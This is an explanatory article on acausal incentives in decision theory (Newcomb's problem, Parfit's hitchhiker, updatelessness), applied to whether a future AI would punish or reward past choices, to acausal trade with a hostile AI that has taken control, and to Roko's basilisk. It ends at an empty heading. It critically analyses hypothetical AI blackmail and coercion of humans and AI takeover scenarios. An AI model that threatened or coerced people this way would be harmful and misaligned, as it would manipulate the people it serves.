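# Acausal Incentives and Future AI: Can an AI That Does Not Yet Exist Give Anyone a Reason to Act Now?

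## What is an acausal incentive?

An acausal incentive is a reason to act that comes from how another agent would respond to one's choice or policy, when one's act cannot cause that response. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain, and grew out of a dispute among philosophers over whether a rational choice should depend only on its effects. Much of that dispute concerns thought experiments about money in boxes and prisoners in separate rooms, but some writers on artificial intelligence argue that an AI that does not yet exist could threaten or reward people living now, or that an AI hostile to humanity might spare it in return for benefits in other possible worlds. Both arguments depend on at least one agent acting for the sake of a response it cannot cause.

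### Anticipation and acausal dependence

People often act on expectations about the future, and this raises no such puzzle. A woman of thirty pays into a pension because she believes she will one day be old and want the money. Her present belief causes her to save. Nothing that happens when she is seventy affects what she does at thirty, and if she dies at forty she will still have saved. A person who fears a future AI may be in the same position. Suppose a man gives money to an AI laboratory because he expects a later machine to punish those who held back. His expectation causes him to give, and he would have given the money even if the machine had turned out to be indifferent to him.

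His act can also affect the machine in the ordinary causal way, though the machine cannot affect what he does now. His gift leaves records, and an AI that comes later could read them and treat him accordingly. If so, his act would cause the response, much as a driver's speeding causes the fine. Any decision theory can account for this kind of reason. To weigh it, he has to estimate how likely the punishment is and how bad it would be.

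The AI is the one that needs an acausal incentive. By the time it can punish anyone, the man has already given or not given, and punishing him cannot change that. Punishment uses up resources and, in the ordinary sense, achieves nothing. The AI has a strategic reason to punish only if the man's earlier choice somehow depended on what the AI would do, even though the AI's act could not cause that choice. Someone who thinks the AI would lack an acausal incentive has little reason to expect the punishment, unless he expects it on other grounds, such as spite.

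In other cases, there is no causal link in either direction. Two civilisations may be so far apart that light can never travel between them, or two agents may inhabit different possible worlds. Neither can send the other anything or check whether the other has kept a bargain. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use pocket calculators to explain how one could still depend on the other. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe each add 6,288 and 1,048, both will show 7,336. Neither display causes the other, and the two builders may have discovered arithmetic independently, yet anyone who reads one display knows what is on the other. There is no such dependence between a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo that both happen to be pink, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the Parisian owner had bought a green one. Yudkowsky and Soares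 call the relation between the two sums "subjunctive dependence", meaning that both systems compute the same function and their behaviour depends on it. In the acausal proposals, one agent's decision and another agent's prediction of it correspond to the two displays.

The philosopher John Leslie had described something close to this much earlier. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), he imagined a deterministic universe with two mirror-image halves, in which a double matches his every movement. By throwing a stone in his half, he can make certain that a stone flies in the other, but he does not cause it to fly, since the double's own hand accelerates it. Leslie called this "quasi-causing". Unlike causing, it is reciprocal, and it can work backwards in time without backward causation. If a computer runs a model of him that develops faster than he does, then by choosing now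 he quasi-causes a choice that the model has already made.

On Leslie's account, acausal incentives require only an accurate enough replica in the past. Ordinary physics allows such a replica, though it may be very hard to obtain. A common misunderstanding is that acausal incentives require a signal from the future.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted her choice, and has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would one-box.

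| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. Taking one box would be good news, because it would suggest that the million is there. To see how good the predictor has to be, let p be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever way she chooses, and let value be proportional to money. The expected values are then:

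- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

For an EDT agent, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when p × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, that is, when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives the general form of this threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. If the predictor is better at spotting one-boxers than two-boxers, the average of the two accuracies must exceed the threshold. The threshold is low here because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) infers that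 problems with this structure are fairly common, since with high enough stakes a predictor need hardly beat chance. It mentions employers who judge whether staff are trustworthy, and adds that a predictor with access to an AI's source code could be much more accurate than an employer. The same arithmetic explains why acausal arguments about AI can look compelling on thin evidence, since a very weak prediction appears to suffice if someone stipulates a large enough prize or penalty.

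Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects. The million is already in the box or already absent, and nothing a CDT agent does now can change that. If q is her probability that it is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect her choice. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, where s is the hidden state of the world and a is the act, an EDT agent weights outcomes by P(s | a), the probability of the state given the act, and a CDT agent weights them by the unconditional probability P(s).

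Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. It belongs to a wider family called logical decision theory. An FDT agent also takes one box, but for a different reason than an EDT agent. The predictor has built a model of how she decides, so she treats the model and herself as two calculators doing the same sum. She compares a world where her procedure outputs "one box" and the box is probably full with one where it outputs "both" and the box is probably empty.

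EDT and FDT agree about the boxes but disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In its imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them cancer. An agent who does not know whether she has the lesion enjoys smoking a little and wants very much to live. On the simplest version of EDT, she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion and so probably cancer. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking does her no harm. An FDT agent smokes too, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, the correlation is merely statistical, like the one between the two pink calculators. FDT therefore admits fewer acausal incentives than EDT, because under FDT a correlation counts only if something at the other end computes or predicts the agent's decision.

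### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Another person can take the predictor's place, so none of this depends on a fanciful predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, each alone in a room, choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0).

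Now let the other player be a near copy, who thinks much as the agent does, and let m be the chance that the two choose alike. For an EDT agent the values are:

- cooperate: 3 × m + 0 × (1 − m) = 3m
- defect: 1 × m + 5 × (1 − m) = 5 − 4m

She cooperates when 7m exceeds 5, which means the chance m that the two choices match is above 5/7, or about 71.4%. At 90%, cooperation is worth 2.7 and defection 1.4, so she cooperates. At 60%, cooperation is worth 1.8 and defection 2.6, so she defects. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use the 90% case, with slightly different payoffs, to answer the objection that nobody meets an exact copy of herself.

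A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability c to the other player's cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 3c and defection 1 + 4c, which is larger for every c. She therefore defects even against a perfect duplicate, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating. An FDT agent cooperates with a perfect duplicate because a single procedure produces both choices. With a near copy, she must also consider why their choices tend to match. If they match because both players use the same reasoning, that counts in favor of cooperating. If they match because both players are tired or grew up distrustful, the match may be no more useful to her than the lesion. Since 90% agreement could have either source, an FDT agent may need closer resemblance than the 5/7 threshold suggests.

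Lewis argued that this is the same problem as Newcomb's. Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand alone, so the other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction. He also argued that the predictive process can run before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction, provided that some process occurs which could warrant one. That process could be the behaviour of a replica, and the replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. These looser conditions matter for the arguments about AI, in which the agents may be separated by centuries or may never share a world.

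Lewis thought that a rational agent should defect against a twin, however alike they are. Leslie drew the opposite conclusion from the same observations. He imagined an actor who tries to copy a person's movements but fails 8% of the time. This would be ordinary, if imperfect, causation, and nobody would ignore it when choosing which button to press. Leslie saw no reason to treat a replica with the same error rate differently. With a million minutes of freedom at stake against a thousand, he would cooperate even if the copying failed 49% of the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, by contrast, an EDT agent would defect if the failure rate were above 2/7, or about 29%. Deciding what either agent should do therefore requires knowing the payoffs and estimating how often the two would match, as well as knowing that they are similar.

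### The case for causal decision theory and against it

The main argument for CDT is that the purpose of a choice is to produce outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that a good decision aims at the good and not just at signs of the good. A friend who could see into Newcomb's opaque box would want the agent to take both boxes, whatever he saw there. An agent who responds to signs can also be manipulated, as Soares and Fallenstein illustrate with a blackmail case. An AI that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He then writes to ask for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. On receiving the letter, an EDT agent reasons that paying would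 mean there is no scandal, so it pays, even though the payment has no effect on the scandal. An agent disposed to pay loses about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an agent disposed to refuse.

Some defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which holds that a reflective agent would not fall into such traps. Once she notices her own craving for a cigarette, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she may as well smoke. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to base acausal incentives on EDT, because by the same reasoning an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires well enough will take both of Newcomb's boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that EDT and CDT may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does. Soares and Fallenstein offer the blackmail case as one that the tickle defence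 does not cover.

The best-known argument against CDT is that its followers end up poorer, since one-boxers nearly always get a million dollars and two-boxers nearly always get a thousand. Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich* (1981) that the predictor has arranged for irrationality to be "richly pre-rewarded", and that a rational person can do nothing about it once the boxes are in front of her. He conceded, with regret, that one-boxers can consistently reject this description. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) has a fictional two-boxer argue that the mark of rationality is creating wealth, not having it. Two-boxing always adds the thousand dollars that a one-boxer leaves behind, whatever the predictor put in the opaque box.

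As a compromise, a causal decision theorist can say that people should cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor looks, even though taking one box remains irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares think this counts against CDT. They argue that a CDT agent would gladly sign a binding promise to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, but would never sign a promise not to smoke in the lesion case, so she must herself see a difference between the two cases that matters to decisions. They also find it odd that people who follow the correct theory of rationality should want to stop following it as soon as they can. Some causal decision theorists accept this consequence and don't consider it a flaw.

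Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT has its own gap. An FDT agent has to imagine her decision procedure yielding an output that it does not in fact yield, which is like imagining that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something else. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities. Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. That reply may be enough for simple puzzles, since everyone can see what the predictor would have done. It is less reassuring when we ask how a human's vague picture of an unbuilt machine would have differed if the machine's procedure had been different.

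Philosophers disagree about which decision theory is right. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that Newcomb cases support CDT, that other examples support EDT, and that only a new account gets all of them right. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the Newcomb question in 2020, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% towards one, and 31% gave some other answer. Specialists lean further towards CDT. Of 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one, according to a forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. That is a small group, and a vote does not settle a philosophical question, but treating acausal incentives as established is a minority position among those who have studied the matter most. A majority for CDT among philosophers would not show that a future AI will follow it, because an AI could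 respond to acausal incentives even if doing so were irrational.

### Four kinds of proposal

The word "acausal" covers several proposals about AI that differ in who has to respond to whom.

In an acausal threat, the target receives no message and has to respond to a prediction of what the threatener will do. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a supposed future AI that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to build it. Only the threatener benefits, and whether the threat is worth making depends on how the target would react. A second blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein illustrates this dependence. A researcher has a computer virus that would cost both him and a share-trading AI at least $150 million. He will release it, and demand $100 million to stop it, only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, since $100 million is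 less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases it. He would not release it against an agent that would refuse. The case differs from an acausal threat in that the researcher sends his demand, whereas the target of an acausal threat has to work out for herself that the threat exists and what it demands.

In an acausal trade, each party benefits the other because it predicts that the other will do its part. For example, a hostile AI that has taken control of one possible world might leave humanity a share of it. In return, in another possible world where humans succeeded in building an AI that shares their aims, that AI might devote some resources to what the hostile AI wanted. Each side must care about events it will never observe. Each side's conduct must also meet a sensitivity condition, which requires it to vary with what the other would actually do, not merely with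 a guess about it. Otherwise either party could keep its resources and lose nothing. A threatener also needs its target's conduct to meet this condition, because it gains nothing by punishing people whose choices never depended on the punishment.

A third proposal uses a simulation. Somebody simulates an AI's situation and rewards the AI inside for behaving well, hoping that a real AI, unable to tell whether it is simulated, will behave well too. In the simulation, good behaviour causes the reward, so even a CDT agent could have a reason to comply. Suppose such an agent gives probability s to being in the simulation, values the reward at R, and loses C by behaving well in either place. It complies when s × R is greater than C, so if s is one in ten, R must be more than ten times C. The agent needs no counterpart that mirrors its reasoning, and its incentive is strictly speaking causal, though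 uncertain. Writers group this proposal with the acausal ones because it too would let people influence an AI that they will never meet.

In cooperation among similar reasoners, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of how others who think alike are choosing. It helps their values because doing so would be evidence that they help its own. This involves no bargain, and nobody has to respond to anyone in particular. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) extends this reasoning from one near copy to many distant agents. The case for cooperating again depends mainly on how likely the choices are to match, which the agent has to estimate for beings it knows almost nothing about.

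EDT gives an agent a reason to cooperate with near copies of itself, but it gives a future AI little reason to carry out the threat. If the AI already knows from its records who helped to build it and who did not, its decision to punish people tells it nothing more about them, so on both EDT and CDT it loses something by punishing them and gains nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. When the agent can see the million, CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, and only the FDT agent leaves the thousand behind. An AI that punished or rewarded people for choices it already knew about, purely for the sake of having influenced them, would have to be more like the FDT agent, or be an updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in.

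## Why would a future AI reward or punish choices already made?

The question of why an AI would punish people for choices they have already made, called the follow-through problem, also applies to rewards. Suppose one engineer refused to help build an AI that has since taken power, and another helped because she expected a share of its wealth. The AI already has the benefit of her work, so by causal reasoning, rewarding her would be as pointless as punishing the engineer who refused.

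Governments have a causal reason to punish crimes they can no longer prevent, because punishment may deter other people. An AI with rivals or trading partners might likewise keep its threats and promises to protect its reputation. It would lose that reason if it had permanent control and no one left to influence. Proponents of the acausal arguments need a reason that would hold even then, and they look for it in the AI's policies instead of its individual acts.

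In a simple example, each person who helps is worth 100 units to the AI, and punishing a refuser uses up 1 unit. Out of every hundred people, ten would help an AI that never punished anyone, and twelve would help an AI that punished every refuser. The lenient AI ends up with 1,000 units. The punishing AI gets 1,200 and uses 88 on punishments, which leaves 1,112. If punishment brought in only one extra helper per two hundred people, the punishing AI would end up with 960.5, less than the lenient one. Promising rewards may also leave the AI with more than threatening punishment. If a reward of 5 units per helper attracted the same twelve people, the AI would keep 1,140.

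These calculations assume that the number of helpers depends on what the AI would actually do. If the same twelve would help out of fear even though the AI never punished anyone, leniency would yield 1,200 and beat both alternatives. Even where punishment is the best policy, the AI still loses 1 unit by punishing someone who has already refused. It would do so for the sake of the policy only if it cared how good the policy looked before anyone chose.

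### Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging

Decision theorists study this conflict between policy and act in a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller stranded in the desert will die unless a passing driver takes her to the city. The driver wants $1,000, which she can withdraw only after they arrive, when he cannot make her pay. He is good at reading people and will take her only if he predicts that she will pay.

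Suppose the traveller values her life at $1,000,000 and the driver's predictions are right 99% of the time. If she is disposed to pay, she loses $10,990 on average, mostly because the driver occasionally misjudges her and leaves her behind, compared with $990,000 if she is disposed to refuse. Being disposed to pay is better whenever the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

But by the time she reaches the cash machine, she is already safe. CDT and EDT agents then keep the money, just as both take the second box in Newcomb's problem when they can see the million. A driver who predicts well foresees this and leaves them in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares count the case in favour of FDT, because FDT agents pay and so get the ride. An FDT agent pays because the driver's prediction depended on the same procedure she is now using to decide, while an updateless agent pays because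 paying was the best policy before the driver looked at her.

Counterfactual mugging is a harsher test. A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he gives the agent $1,000 if she would have paid him $100 on heads. On heads, he asks her for the $100 and gives her nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $1,000 minus half of $100, or $450, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. (Paying is still the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 55% of the time.) If the coin lands heads, an updateless agent therefore hands over the $100. CDT and EDT agents keep it, although both would have been glad to commit to paying before the toss.

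The hitchhiker gets something for her money, since people who pay drivers tend to get home alive. The agent who pays on heads gets nothing in the actual world and pays for the sake of one that might have existed. An AI that rewards the engineer who helped it resembles the hitchhiker, because it has already received his help. An AI that punishes the engineer who refused is closer to the agent on heads, because its threat failed to move him and any benefit lies in possible worlds where he would have given in. Punishment is therefore harder to defend than reward, even for someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay.

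### What a causal agent would change about itself

A CDT agent can foresee these situations. If it can rewrite its own decision procedure, it has a reason to do so before it meets a driver like Parfit's. But that reason applies only to predictions the rewrite can still affect, so it doesn't show that any sufficiently capable AI would end up honouring predictions in general. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself on Monday, and two drivers with perfect judgement may come across it in the desert later that week. The rewrite can influence the driver who will inspect its program on Tuesday, but not the one who inspected it on Sunday and made up his mind then.

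1. On Monday, the agent compares the programs it could install by what installing each of them would cause.
2. Installing a program that pays the Tuesday driver causes him to predict payment and rescue the agent. The agent gains $1,000,000 and pays $1,000, so it comes out $999,000 ahead.
3. Installing a program that pays the Sunday driver causes nothing useful. If he has already decided to rescue the agent, paying him just costs $1,000. If he has decided against it, the agent will never have the chance to pay.
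4. The agent therefore installs a program that pays drivers who inspect it after the change and refuses to pay the others.

Everyone who lived and died before the change is in the Sunday driver's position. If an AI first rewrites itself in 2040, the rewrite cannot cause anything a person believed about it in 2026. The AI may have good reason to become trustworthy towards people and machines that can inspect it from 2040 onwards, and even to become the kind of agent that carries out threats against them. But it gains no reason to reward or punish people for what they did earlier. The exception is an AI that suspects it is a simulation being run to make the prediction, because its choice would then cause the prediction in the ordinary way.

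For an EDT agent, the limit depends on what it knows. Before it reads the records of what people did, it might treat its own decision to become a punisher as evidence that people foresaw a punisher and helped, which could give it a reason to commit to punishing past choices. Once it has read the records, it no longer has that reason. An AI trained on an enormous collection of human writing would already know a good deal about what people did by the time it could make such a decision, so it may lose this reason early.

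### The dispute over updatelessness

Advocates of updatelessness see a rule with a cut-off date as an ad hoc fix. They think an agent should not have to rewrite itself to do well, since it can act at each moment as its earlier self would have wanted. In his reply to MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the researcher Abram Demski argues that an updateless agent gets the highest expected value according to its own prior, the probabilities it started with. He adds that some process has to put agents into any decision problem, and that we should judge them by how they do across all the situations that process could have produced.

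An updateless agent still uses evidence. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but, after tasting both, prefers hummus. He suggests that judging by the prior would have her choose avocado. Demski answers that the best policy, even according to the prior, is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. Yudkowsky makes the same point in a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), describing learning as responding to new information the way one's past self would have wanted. An updateless agent therefore behaves like other agents in most situations and differs only when others have acted on a prediction of its policy.

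MacAskill's main objection is that FDT's behaviour in those cases can be appalling. In his example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there after predicting that the agent would take the right box, and left a note explaining this. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what she did. Under FDT, she should take the left box. As a policy adopted in advance, taking the left box is excellent, because it saves $100 almost every time and is worth the risk unless death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks that the policy's advantages in advance are irrelevant to someone who can see the bomb. He argues that an agent who knows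 for certain what each act will bring should choose the one with the best result.

Demski accepts FDT's recommendation and points out that the problem's description implies that the agent could have faced an empty left-hand box. He and MacAskill agree about which policy an agent should want before the prediction, but disagree about whether that policy gives her any reason to follow it afterwards. MacAskill favours the causal decision theorist's usual compromise, which recommends being disposed to pay drivers but not actually paying them. He adds that the best procedure to put into an AI would depend on messy facts about the world and the AI's computing power, and would not look like CDT, EDT or FDT.

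The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he considers someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, with no chance of being blackmailed again. FDT tells him to refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave refusers alone. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better, since that depends on what one counts. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, refusers may do better because they receive fewer threats, but not in a world where somebody sets out to punish followers of FDT. One reply to such examples, in the discussion of *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, is that anybody can invent a world that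 punishes any given theory, so these worlds don't test which theory is best.

Another of Schwarz's examples resembles the situation of an AI that owes its existence to earlier choices. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing. Under FDT he should therefore have children, accepting misery to secure a birth that has already happened. An AI that rewarded its builders in order to have been built would reason in much the same way.

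In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni offers a general explanation of why the earlier plan lacks authority. He draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats a person at two different times as two decision-makers who share most of their values but have different evidence. The earlier one may bind the later one if she can, but merely intending that the later one should pay does not bind her, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. Joe Carlsmith notes that the hitchhiker would happily strap on a bomb that would blow off her arm if she failed to pay, and asks why she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni quotes this challenge and answers with a comparison. Suppose the hitchhiker's mother, who values her daughter's life as much as the daughter does, meets her and the driver in the city, and the driver, who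 is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. She seems to have no reason to do it. The comparison is persuasive if a later self is as separate from an earlier one as a mother is from her daughter, but an updateless agent would deny that the two selves are that separate.

To win this argument, defenders of updatelessness would have to give the woman at the cash machine a reason to pay that does not rest on odds she has since discarded. The critics already grant that her earlier self wanted her to pay, so showing that is not enough. The critics still have to answer the complaint that people who follow their theories would rather abandon those theories. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, raises this complaint about counterfactual mugging in the discussion of Soto's post. He argues that before the coin toss, even an agent who foresees all her later choices would turn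 herself into someone who pays, so her theory lacks "self-endorsement". Another participant objected that treating this as a fault begs the question.

Soto sympathises with the idea of judging policies in advance, but doubts that it would make powerful AIs behave in any one way. Letting new information change one's actions helps in some situations and allows exploitation in others. An updateless agent has to use its prior to judge which situations are which, and agents with different priors will judge differently. In the game of chicken, an agent whose prior is that opponents usually swerve may commit itself to driving straight on. If its opponent has reached the same conclusion, they crash. Soto doesn't expect intelligence to remove the difficulty, since cleverer agents are better at finding ways both to cooperate and to cheat. Whether an updateless AI would punish past choices also depends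 on its prior. If its prior was that hardly any humans respond to such threats, it would be lenient, for the same reason that the AI in the earlier calculation should be lenient when punishment attracts too few extra helpers.

### An AI whose decision procedure came from training

The limit on self-modification applies to an AI that starts out as a CDT agent, and a future AI may not start out as one. Developers train today's AI systems by repeatedly adjusting a network according to how well it performs, and this process could in principle produce an updateless agent directly. Such an agent would recognise no cut-off date and would have no reason to adopt one, since by its own standards it already chooses correctly.

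There is no obvious reason why training would lead an AI to punish people for decisions made before it existed, since doing so would not help it with any ordinary task. The tendency could still arise as a by-product. For example, a system might learn during training to keep promises and carry out warnings, then extend the habit to bargains that nobody had made with it. This is a guess about how habits generalise, and relying on it would require evidence from actual systems.

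The usual argument for updatelessness also fits such an AI poorly. The hitchhiker was once in the desert, with a real interest in being the kind of person who pays. A trained AI was never in a comparable position with respect to its own creation, because by the time it can reason, people have already built it. DiGiovanni objects to such updateless arguments by saying that no earlier self ever "floated around in a void" wondering whether it would exist. A committed updateless agent could answer that it evaluates policies from a hypothetical starting point, but it would then have to specify which one. As Soto's argument shows, that choice may determine whether it punishes anyone.

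Whether a future AI would reward or punish past choices also depends on what it cares about. According to one reply to MacAskill, updateless decision theory assigns value to whole histories of the world, so it cannot represent an agent that cares only about what happens to this particular copy of itself. A system that wanted only reward for itself, here and now, would have little reason to make sacrifices to benefit its counterparts in other possible worlds.

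An AI's values could also make it follow through, without any unusual decision theory. Schwarz suggests that an engineer who wanted an agent to resist blackmail should build a CDT agent with a vengeful streak, which would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than pay. An AI that liked revenge would punish the engineer who refused to help it, and an AI with something like gratitude would reward the one who did. Neither AI would have an acausal incentive, since each would be doing what it enjoys. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, similarly proposes treating the whole dispute as one about a separate consideration, "cooperating with your past self". If he is right, whether an AI follows through depends on whether it cares about that, which we can't learn from proofs about ideal agents.

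### Can people bind their later selves?

Humans who make promises to a future AI also face the problem of keeping them. Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), proposes that a successful future civilisation should reward simulated AIs that spare humanity, and says that he would put a lot of his own resources into it. But by the time anyone could give the reward, things would already have gone well in his world. The reward would use resources that he and others could put to other uses, and it would not change what an AI had done in a less fortunate world.

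In comments under that post, DiGiovanni asked Dai why he expected his future self to honour a commitment to updateless decision theory when that self would prefer not to. Dai replied that he no longer fully endorses the theory, although he still thinks it is better than any other specific approach he knows. He added that if his future self follows something like it, he will do so because he considers it right at that time, not because he committed to it earlier. He was even more opposed to permanently building the theory into AIs.

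They also disagreed about what the wish to bind oneself shows. DiGiovanni said that he cares only about the real world, not about worlds that might have existed. Dai found it strange that the earlier self should then want to overrule the later one, since both care about the same real world and the later self knows everything the earlier one knew and more. DiGiovanni answered that the later self's position also changes its incentives. In the desert, the earlier self benefits if the driver predicts payment, but by the time the later self reaches the cash machine, the driver has already acted on that prediction. The earlier self's wish to bind the later one can therefore be explained as a wish to influence the driver, without supposing that either self has made a mistake. This does not show that the later self has any reason to cooperate.

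People do bind themselves in everyday life, but mostly with help. Someone who promises to keep a friend's secret would feel guilty about telling it, and someone who resolves to go to the gym will probably still want the results later. DiGiovanni doubts that such motives carry over to cases like the hitchhiker's, in which the later self can see exactly what she would gain by breaking her word. Schwarz argues that an agent who really had bound herself would only be carrying out a plan when the moment came, not making a decision. A contract or a trust fund can help bind people for decades, if courts and trustees survive to enforce it. Nobody has a way to bind a civilisation for as long as Matolcsi's proposal may need. An AI trying to work out whether humans would pay would therefore learn more from estimating what their descendants will want than from their promises.

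## Does the threat known as Roko's basilisk give anyone a reason to act?

The best-known acausal threat appeared in July 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI that Yudkowsky had founded. A user called Roko imagined a powerful, benevolent future AI that would want to exist as soon as possible. He suggested that it might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risk of human extinction but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing it. Fear of punishment would make people give more and so improve the odds of a good outcome. Roko called this unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian", according to LessWrong's article *Roko's basilisk*. The threat is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument would supposedly put a person at risk.

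Roko argued that an AI would blackmail people if it had the values and the kind of decision theory that Yudkowsky had proposed. The theory was timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, under which two agents who know enough about each other can cooperate without contact. Yudkowsky had also proposed that an AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", his term for pursuing human goals in a way that leaves room for moral progress.

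The LessWrong article explains the mechanism with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob, whose program rewards her if she left him a large sum of money and punishes her if she didn't. Suppose Alice has an exact copy of the program and is certain that someone will run it one day. She can then work out what Bob will do before he exists, and she seems to have a reason to leave the money. That reason disappears if Bob follows causal decision theory, because he would see no point in rewarding or punishing a choice already made, and Alice could see that in his program. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he can treat the calculation in Alice's head as a copy of his own and carry out the threat because of its effect on her. Roko put living people in Alice's place and a future AI in Bob's.

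Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons in this way about humanity's values. When a commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the developers' gates than donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* says his own way out was to buy a lottery ticket, since he would win in some branch of the quantum universe. Many popular accounts later wrongly described his warning as an appeal for money.

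### The deletion and what followed

Yudkowsky responded with an angry comment calling Roko an idiot, then deleted the post and its discussion and banned the subject. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky gave these as one reason for the ban. His other reason was that people who thought about distant blackmailers in enough detail might give the blackmailers a motive to carry out their threats. In the same comment, he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew enough detail to do it, and he wasn't sure that he did either.

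The ban lasted for years and made the idea famous. Editors at RationalWiki inferred from it that LessWrong's users accepted the argument, and their account became the main source for outsiders because nobody could discuss it on LessWrong. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Yudkowsky joined a Reddit discussion of the comic. According to users in the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd*, Reddit moderators removed his comment as antagonistic and later restored it. One user in the thread thought that RationalWiki might have misrepresented the argument, but that Yudkowsky could hardly complain after censoring the topic for so long.

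Yudkowsky has since written that he acted "very foolishly". He says he thought Roko's scenario was obviously wrong but feared that somebody might find a variant that worked. He thought that posting the idea was a bad thing to do to people, however unlikely the danger, because hearing it could not benefit anyone. He also regrets not making clear that his anger did not mean he agreed with Roko. This account fits the doubts he expressed in 2010. Still, readers had some excuse for misunderstanding him, because his comment warned them in capital letters against a particular way of thinking.

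There is no good count of the people who have believed the argument. Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, reported that only a few members seemed to take it very seriously. RationalWiki's article says that some do, and that LessWrong and Yudkowsky advocate almost all of the argument's premises but not its conclusion. LessWrong has an interest in its own reputation, and its article points out that outside reports offer no evidence of widespread belief except the ban.

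### What the argument assumes

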